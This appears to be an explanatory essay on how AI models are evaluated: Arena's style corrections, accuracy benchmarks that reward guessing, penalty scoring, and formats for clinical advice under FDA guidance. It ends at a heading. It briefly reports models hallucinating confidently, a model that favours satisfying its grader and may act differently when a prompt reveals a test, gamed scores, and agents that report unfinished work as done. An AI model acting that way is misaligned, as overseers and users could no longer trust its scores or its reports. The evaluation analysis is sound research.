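Public leaderboards compare models from different companies. On the best-known one, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. A model can therefore rank higher because voters like its style, even if its answers are no more accurate.

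LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, a statistical correction that adds a term for each style feature to the difference between the two models' scores. With length alone, the log-odds that model A beats model B become *β*A − *β*B + *γz*, where *z* is a standardized version of the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. By this measure, an answer of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) is much longer than one of 20, since 20/60 is 0.33, but an answer of 520 tokens is barely longer than one of 500, since 20/1,020 is 0.02. The regression estimates *γ* and the models' scores together from all the votes, so a model no longer gets credit for votes that length can explain.

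Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time. That was enough to change the rankings. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

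Style control may correct too much or too little for style. A longer answer is sometimes better because it works through the problem step by step, and the regression cannot fully separate that benefit from voters' preference for length. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomized trials. In August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped using style control by default for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

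Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to the regression and found that "very positive" answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With this correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell in the rankings, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The correction adjusts for enthusiasm but not agreement, so a model that calmly endorses everything the user says would keep its advantage, and none of Arena's corrections measures whether an answer is true.

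Companies can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing on Arena, including 27 variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 variants were equally good, chance alone would make the best score about two standard errors too high on average. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its release.

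Arena has also begun to measure more than preference. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents that uses data from real sessions, including how often users download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or have to try again. An index added in October covers failures such as unauthorized actions and false reports of finished work. Some of these measures still depend on users noticing a problem, but a pleasant style affects them less than it affects preference votes.

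### What user ratings catch

User ratings can reveal faults that an accuracy test misses. If a chatbot answers a tenant's question by quoting the right clause of the lease in legal language the tenant cannot follow, an accuracy test may mark the answer correct. It may also mark a true statement correct even if it does not answer the question. The tenant would notice either problem immediately. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually meant something had gone wrong.

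Users also know what they asked for, so their ratings can reflect requests that an answer key could not anticipate. When Arena analysed tone, "very negative" answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some people had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. In the GPT-4o case, user feedback after the release was among the signals that alerted OpenAI within two days to a problem its automated tests had missed.

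A drop in user ratings is a good reason to investigate a new version, but a rise is weaker evidence that its advice has improved. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. It proposed scoring accuracy separately from other qualities. This made AI graders considerably better at judging factual accuracy but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings.

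## Accuracy tests that reward guessing

Scoring accuracy separately stops a pleasant style from hiding errors, but most accuracy tests count only right answers, which rewards guessing. If two models can reliably answer the same questions, the one that guesses at the rest will score higher than the one that answers "I don't know", because some of the guesses will be right. Developers who choose models by accuracy will therefore tend to choose ones that guess, and users will get the guesses in the same confident tone as the other answers.

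In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that accuracy tests that reward guessing are a main reason chatbots still confidently state falsehoods. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they began the project.

### Why models make up facts

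Some of a language model's falsehoods come from false statements in the text it first learns to predict. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained on a large, finite collection of entirely true text would still produce some falsehoods.

The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting true statements from false ones. Half the statements to be sorted are true, and half are errors picked at random. A statement counts as true if the language model gives it a high enough probability. If the model sorts a share *m* of the statements wrongly, the share of falsehoods in its own writing is at least 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*, where *V* is the number of valid responses and *E* is the number of possible errors. The term *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of its training text, and ordinary training keeps it small.

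A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is about 0.005. A model that cannot distinguish the right date from a wrong one misclassifies about half the statements. Twice that rate is close to 1, so nearly every birthday the model generates will be made up.

Whether a model can learn a fact depends largely on how often the fact appears in the training text. Capital cities appear constantly, and models rarely get them wrong. A person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate for such facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a newly trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Errors have other causes too. For example, models read text in chunks instead of letters, which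 makes it hard for them to count the letters in a word.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Adding more "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough, because the model would learn how often the writers admitted ignorance, and its own knowledge has different gaps. The later stages of training could teach it where those gaps are, and they do reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think the way developers measure progress slows it down.

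### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing scores slightly higher on average than answering "I don't know". The same holds for any question the model has some chance of getting right.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which pose expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs. The tenth, WildBench, uses AI graders to score responses on a ten-point scale. The graders are instructed to give 3 or 4 points to a response that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a hallucination.

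OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. For *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and got a similar result: 16.0% accuracy for GPT-5-mini and 20.6% for o4-mini. They then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. The older model had scored higher before this instruction only because it guessed more often.

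GPT-5-mini guessed on another 62% of the questions, which added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. Fewer than one in ten of these guesses was right, so abstaining had generally been the better choice.

These results show that accuracy scores give developers a reason to prefer models that guess, but not how often developers act on that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on this test, so at least one developer was willing to accept a lower score in return for fewer errors.

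### Taking points off for wrong answers

Some exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI models. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1.

If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering pays when this is more than 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, and cancelling the *pt* on both sides leaves *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is higher than the threshold. A threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 points. (The 2025 version gives 2 points for this threshold, which is a slip.)

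Suppose tenants ask a chatbot 100 questions about their leases. Its accuracy is 95% on 60 of them and 25% on the other 40, and it can distinguish the two groups. If it answers every question, it gets 57 + 10 = 67 right and 3 + 30 = 33 wrong. If it abstains on the 40 harder questions, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong.

| Threshold *t* | Points lost per wrong answer | Score if it answers all 100 | Score if it abstains on the hard 40 |
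| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 67 | 57 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 58.75 | 56.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 34 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −32 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −230 | 30 |

The guessing chatbot scores ten points higher on plain accuracy, but 80 points lower when each error loses 3 points. The ranking reverses at a threshold of 0.25, the guessing chatbot's reliability on the hard questions. Tenants would notice the difference mainly in how far they could trust the answers they got, since 67% of the guessing chatbot's answers are right, compared with 95% of the other's.

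### Stating the penalty in the question

Many researchers have penalized errors, but usually without including the penalty in the model's instructions. Without that information, a model cannot work out when a guess is worthwhile, and developers can reasonably disagree about what the penalty should have been. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open-rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule. A question might end with a note that a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If there is no penalty, the instruction is to make a best guess.

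When the question states the rule, one model can do best at every threshold if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstains otherwise. The 2025 version calls this behavioral calibration. Evaluators can test for it by comparing the shares of right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability. Kalai and colleagues also want established benchmarks to state the rule in their questions, because a separate honesty test has little influence alongside dozens of accuracy scores.

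They tried the idea on four models with the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to see whether each kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows average scores per question without and then with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | 1-point penalty, rule not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | 1-point penalty, rule stated |
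| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowered every model's score. With open rubrics, it improved every score, including accuracy, but the accuracy gain came from a modified safeguard. Abstaining could earn nothing in the accuracy condition, so the modified version had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The safeguard also raised scores when the researchers deducted a point without warning the model, which suggests that the penalty itself accounts for much of the benefit.

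Without the safeguard, stating the penalty did help the models. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

### Current results

Some widely used tests now penalize errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, publishes three main figures for each model:

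- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is the rule above with *t* = 0.5.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model does not get right. The rest are partial answers and abstentions.

In November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Scores have since risen considerably, even though in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore gets about 12% of questions wrong and gives a partial answer or none to about 9%, which means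 it still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, but neither is among the top three on net score, where third place is 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate and an accuracy of *A* percent has a net score of *A* − 0.04 × (100 − *A*), so a net score of 64 or less means its accuracy is at most about 65%. The Gemini models therefore get far fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.2, but also far fewer wrong.

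Different models have led on accuracy and on hallucination rate since the test began, according to Artificial Analysis's reports at the test's launch in 2025 and in April 2026.

| Date | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025, at launch | Grok 4 | Claude models |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (57%) | Grok 4.20 (17%) |
| Late 2026, revised questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (79%) | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon (4%) |

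The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes the questions a model answers correctly. On 100 questions, a model with 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones has a rate of 57%, while a model with 40 right and 12 wrong has a rate of 20%, even though it makes as many errors and gets far fewer questions right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. It may also be easier for a small model to identify the limits of its knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence.

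Successive versions of one model can differ in the same way. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions from memory. It gives more right answers, so it would rank higher on accuracy alone, but it also gives more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Other tests measure abstention alone. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models to classify microbes with invented names and allowed "NA" as an answer. The share that a model classified anyway ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small version of Llama 3.2. Both models are small, so size does not explain the difference. These models are no longer current, but the wide range suggests that users cannot count on a model to abstain, even when the instructions allow it.

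A headline ranking now also penalizes errors, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the absence of hallucination. The lease chatbot that answers everything would score 6.7 of these 15 points, all for accuracy, while the one that abstains on the hard questions would score about 10.4.

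### When users want an answer anyway

Users may abandon an assistant that keeps answering "I don't know". GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions, and a rival that answers everything may seem more helpful, especially because people tend to give lower ratings to advisors who say they are unsure. None of these benchmarks measures whether users come back, so we can't tell from them how large this risk is.

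The scoring rule can take the risk into account by giving one point for a right answer and deducting *L* points for a wrong one and *c* points for an unanswered question, which delays and annoys the user. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering has the higher expected score when *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*c*, or *p* > (*L* − *c*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 3, raising *c* from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. The cautious lease chatbot loses 40 points for its 40 unanswered questions and ends with 8, still well ahead of −32. The threshold reaches zero only when *c* equals *L*, so plain accuracy is the right measure only for someone for whom leaving a question unanswered is as bad as getting it wrong, such as a contestant in a quiz with no penalties.

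A model that is unsure can also give a partial answer, which is more useful than declining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" instead of inventing an exact date. A lease chatbot could point the tenant to the clause that probably applies and offer a best guess on request. GPT-5-mini needed only a short instruction to switch from abstaining to guessing, so offering guesses on request should be easy to build. Web search also reduces the need to abstain, although some searches will find nothing.

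### When the stakes differ

No single penalty for wrong answers suits everyone. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up a meaning for an acronym does less harm than making up a capacity limit for an elevator. The choice of penalty can also decide which model ranks first. Suppose a model gets 60% of the AA-Omniscience questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4%, so that it answers 1.6% of all the questions wrongly. Its net score is 58.4, below Claude Fable 5.2's 67. If the penalty for each error is 3 points instead of 1, it scores 55.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 43.

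Open rubrics deal with this in a test, because evaluators can state several penalties and compare models at each. They help less with a finished product because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how sure they need the model to be. The designer has to choose a threshold for them, like the cut-off behind a one-word medical recommendation. A fixed penalty also treats all errors on a question alike, although overstating the elevator's limit is more dangerous than understating it.

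### Gaming the score

A program that always answers "I don't know" would get a net score of 0, higher than 36 of the 40 models tested in November 2025. It would also have a hallucination rate of 0% and a perfect result on the invented microbes. In the Intelligence Index, it would get the full 5 points for not hallucinating, as many as a model that guessed on every question and got half of them right.

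Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Like the Brier penalty on its own, calibration error gives a perfect score to a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence each time.

Evaluators can close most of these loopholes by publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and by including a condition with no penalty for wrong answers, where abstaining earns no points. Developers could also train a model on the published questions, but this does not seem to have distorted AA-Omniscience scores. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of 0.2 points between net scores on public and private questions.

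A harder problem is that a stated penalty reveals that the prompt is a test. A model that prioritizes satisfying its grader, as a late version of o3 often did, could abstain when the prompt includes a scoring rule but still guess when a tenant asks about a lease. Evaluators could check for this by leaving out the rule and describing the stakes in ordinary language. If a model abstains no more often when a user mentions that someone's safety depends on the answer, it has probably learned only to follow the scoring rule.

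## One recommendation, a list of options or an alert

When a tool gives advice rather than abstaining, its designer can present the same evidence as an instruction, a list of possibilities, a description of the risk or an alarm. An instruction is the quickest to act on, but it leaves out the most information.

### What an instruction leaves out

Suppose a hospital's software estimates that a patient with a cough and fever has a 60% chance of viral pneumonia, a 35% chance of bacterial pneumonia and a 5% chance of a blood clot in the lung. It could display those figures or just the instruction "Start antibiotics". A doctor who sees only the instruction may not consider a clot, and may wrongly assume that the infection is probably bacterial.

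The instruction also depends on a value judgment. If delaying antibiotics for someone who needs them does four times as much harm as giving them to someone who doesn't, treatment is better when the chance of bacterial pneumonia is above 20%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50%, and this patient should not get antibiotics yet.

*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article on AI decision support, argues that any system that recommends actions must presuppose value judgments of this kind. A descriptive system, which supplies evidence without recommending anything, leaves more of these judgments to the user, but it is still not neutral. For example, a display that gives the risk of missing a heart attack but not the risks of further tests would push doctors towards testing.

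Information about the strength of the evidence can be lost even earlier, when a model summarises research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

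Suppose a drug lowered blood pressure in a trial of 200 men under 60. "The drug lowers blood pressure" is shorter and easier to use than the full finding, but it leaves out who took part. The recommendation "Prescribe the drug" also assumes that the benefit outweighs the side effects, including for a woman of 80. Developers have since replaced all the models studied, but the newer ones among them tended to overgeneralise more than the older ones, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

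### An instruction compared with a flag

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether the wording of bad advice changes how much people follow it. The 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts who took part in 2021 each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Every call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to either send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought he might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

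One group decided without AI. The others saw advice from versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train one version to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag when the model detected a risk of violence, and no flag when it would have recommended medical help.

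Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant bias. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. With biased flags, none of these differences was statistically significant.

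The next table shows how much the advice itself influenced people. Each figure is the odds of calling the police when the model suggested it, divided by the odds when the model did not, so 1 means no influence.

| | Instruction | Flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 (not significant) |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 (not significant) |
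| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 (not significant) |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises that to about 55%, and an odds ratio of 1.57 raises it to about 40%.

The flags seem to have protected people from biased advice mainly by weakening the influence of all advice. Non-experts largely ignored flags from either model. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's, as a designer would want. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found it unreasonable to call the police as often as the biased model recommended. But the confidence intervals for the two figures overlap (1.04 to 2.38 and 0.57 to 1.33), so the difference in how clinicians responded to the two models could be due to chance.

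The analysis also did not score decisions as right or wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether flags improved them. The bias would have disappeared even if participants had not noticed the flags. Because the summaries stated race and religion outright, participants may have been more on guard against prejudice than if a name or an accent had only suggested them.

### One diagnosis, five diagnoses or the reasoning

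A list of options seems a natural compromise, since it shows the alternatives without making the reader start from raw evidence. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to write down a diagnosis for each of 20 real cases, given a short description and at least one scan per case. One group had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

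| Format | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for the whole list | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Within each range in the last column, the figure depends on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. For the list, the column shows how often radiologists gave its first diagnosis when that was wrong.

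The result for the list is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so readers stop searching for a sixth. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped here because radiologists can check it against the scan. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations only increased trust, and participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check them. The list and the reasoning averaged 209 and 189 words, so length does not explain the difference in their results.

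However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as their format, and it was right more often. The reasoning group still did best after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. On those cases, the list group got about 96% right, the reasoning group 94% and the single-diagnosis group 90%. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI help made the most difference.

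The figures for following wrong advice are also uncertain, because GPT-4 made only four to seven errors per format, and not always on the same cases. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a list does not automatically make doctors more critical, but weak evidence that lists make them less critical. The radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which was best.

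Another option is to show fewer alternatives and argue for each. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza) describes a study in which medical students and clinicians see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification, and choose between them. A single system presents both diagnoses in one version, and a separate system defends each in the other. The study has no results yet, and its design will make them hard to interpret. Every participant works through five cases with single recommendations before seeing competing ones, so any improvement may come from practice.

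### Where to set an alert

An alert interrupts people who did not ask for advice, so its designer has to decide how strong the evidence must be to trigger it. Suppose a hospital monitors 1,000 patients for a dangerous infection that 20 of them have. Sensitivity is the share of infected patients who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of uninfected patients who do not.

With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the tool detects 16 of the 20 ill patients and raises false alerts for 98 of the 980 healthy ones. The hospital could instead choose a stricter setting with 60% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

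| | Sensitive setting (80%, 90%) | Strict setting (60%, 97%) | No alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True alerts | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| False alerts | 98 | about 29 | 0 |
| Ill patients missed | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 14% | 29% | – |
| Patients classified correctly | 89.8% | 96.3% | 98.0% |

The strict setting is much easier for staff to work with. They get about 41 alerts instead of 114, and each is twice as likely to be true. But it misses four more patients. The last row doesn't help in choosing between the settings, because a tool that never raised an alert would score highest on it.

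The strict setting avoids about 69 false alerts but misses four more patients, which is roughly 17 false alerts avoided per missed patient. If staff respond to every alert, the sensitive setting is better when missing a patient is more than about 17 times as harmful as a false alert. That is almost certainly true for a deadly infection when an alert takes two minutes to check.

But staff do not respond to every alert. If they act on 60% of alerts at the sensitive setting, they treat 9.6 of the 16 patients it detects. If they act on 85% at the strict setting, because its alerts are fewer and more reliable, they treat 10.2 of the 12 it detects. In general, staff treat more patients at the strict setting if their response rate is more than a third higher (16/12). This assumes that they override true and false alerts equally often. The sensitive setting would do better if staff could tell them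 apart.

Reducing false alerts does not guarantee that users will act on the remaining ones. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians fully followed few red alerts, although experts judged most of the advice behind them sound. Even a true alert creates work, so a designer has to consider that work as well as the number of false alerts.

Alerts can also come in more than one strength, like the yellow bell and red pop-up in the Kenyan clinics' tool. If the two settings in the table are cut-offs on the same score, the hospital could interrupt staff for the 41 highest-scoring patients and put a quiet mark beside the other 73. Staff could look at those 73, four of whom are ill, when they had time.

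The absence of an alert also influences people. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) defines automation bias to include failing to act because no prompt appeared. The eight ill patients whom the strict setting misses could be worse off than if the hospital had no tool, because a nurse who would have checked them may take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

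### How the FDA treats single recommendations

The FDA guidance shows how a regulator has dealt with the choice between one recommendation and several. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device, and so escapes the FDA's device rules, if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
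2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It is meant to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that gives such recommendations to patients instead of professionals fails the third criterion and counts as a device.

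The Act does not specify whether "recommendations" can mean a single recommendation. The FDA answered this in its September 2022 guidance and revised its approach in January 2026. Readers can compare the revision with the earlier text in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), which, despite its title, is a transcript of the September 2022 guidance.

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
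| Single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA deleted this statement and now lists some risk scores as examples where it will not enforce the rules |
| Automation bias | Under criterion 3, with a warning that users are more likely to accept a single output than to accept one from a list | Under criterion 4, without that warning |
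| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4, and some examples still cite criterion 3 as well |

The FDA calls its new approach to single recommendations "enforcement discretion". The software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not require its developer to seek clearance.

Law firms have summarised these changes differently. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, and concludes that more software can now fall outside the definition of a device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) also reports that the FDA removed the passage on automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) correctly reports that the FDA moved that passage to the fourth criterion, but treats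 software that gives a single recommendation as potentially exempt from the definition of a device.

Under the guidance, software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth criterion because the FDA holds that professionals are unlikely to have time to review its advice. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions under the third criterion. In a March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) of the FDA confirmed that time pressure still counts under the fourth. For single recommendations, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the distinction matters because the FDA can withdraw its discretion whenever it chooses.

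In the FDA's examples, the new policy can cover software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. It covers a tool that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single course of care, but not one that does so for back pain after an accident. Alarms for sepsis or stroke remain devices, as does software that uses heart-trace reports and cardiac blood tests to identify possible heart attacks. That last description would presumably fit CoDE-ACS whether it displayed a score or an instruction.

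Presenting a list of options is not enough for software to avoid regulation either. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists follow-up options after a mammogram for doctors who have plenty of time. The FDA still considers it a device because its developer does not adequately explain which information it uses, whether its test data were independent of its training data, or what most influenced the recommendations.

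### The case for and against the change

Much of the published case for the change comes from law firms that advise the industry, but some of their arguments are strong. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2022 guidance seemed to require a list even when only one option made sense. Sidley's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, a response to that guidance, warned that adding unlikely options to a list could do more harm than good. If a patient's symptoms leave little doubt about the diagnosis, four improbable alternatives take time to read and may lead to needless tests.

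Others objected on legal grounds. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argued that the Act requires only that software support or provide recommendations, so the FDA had no basis for excluding risk scores and single options. The FDA also had little evidence for its concern about automation bias, which Cooley points out still rests on one 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice more often with a list than with a single diagnosis, the opposite of what the FDA expected in 2022. That result is too fragile to show that lists are worse, but it is a reason to doubt that they are a safeguard.

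The main objection is that the new policy depends on the term "clinically appropriate", which the FDA has not defined. Arnold & Porter note that the guidance illustrates it only with examples. The developer has to judge first whether a case has just one appropriate option. If a tool wrongly rules out the alternatives, the case will appear to have only one, and that is when a doctor most needs to see the others.

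The examples also fit the idea only loosely. One is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although several drugs often suit the same infection. Another is the long-term heart risk score, which is not a treatment option. The appropriate option can also depend on the patient's and doctor's values, as when choosing an operation for an ovarian tumour.

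Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has often been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry that developers may sell risk scores they have not properly validated. They ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and they find it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without first inviting public comment.

With less review before sale, more depends on the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that developers describe their data and validation studies, and that the output identify missing or unexpected information about the patient. It also wants them to present this in a way that "promotes usability and avoids information overload", with the most relevant facts first and further detail available. This is sensible because a doctor will not read a long technical document during an appointment, but it leaves the developer to choose which facts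 come first. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to check that professionals can review the advice independently, but it does not require them to show that doctors can tell when the single recommendation is wrong.

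## How to show uncertainty

A doctor can judge a recommendation better if the tool also displays how likely it is to be wrong. Designers can express this uncertainty in words, as a probability or as a set of possible answers. For the patient with a 60% chance of viral pneumonia, a 35% chance of bacterial pneumonia and a 5% chance of a blood clot, the display might be:

| Form | Display |
| --- | --- |
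| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems to be viral pneumonia" |
| Probability | "Viral pneumonia: 60%" |
| Prediction set | "Viral or bacterial pneumonia" |

### Verbal hedges

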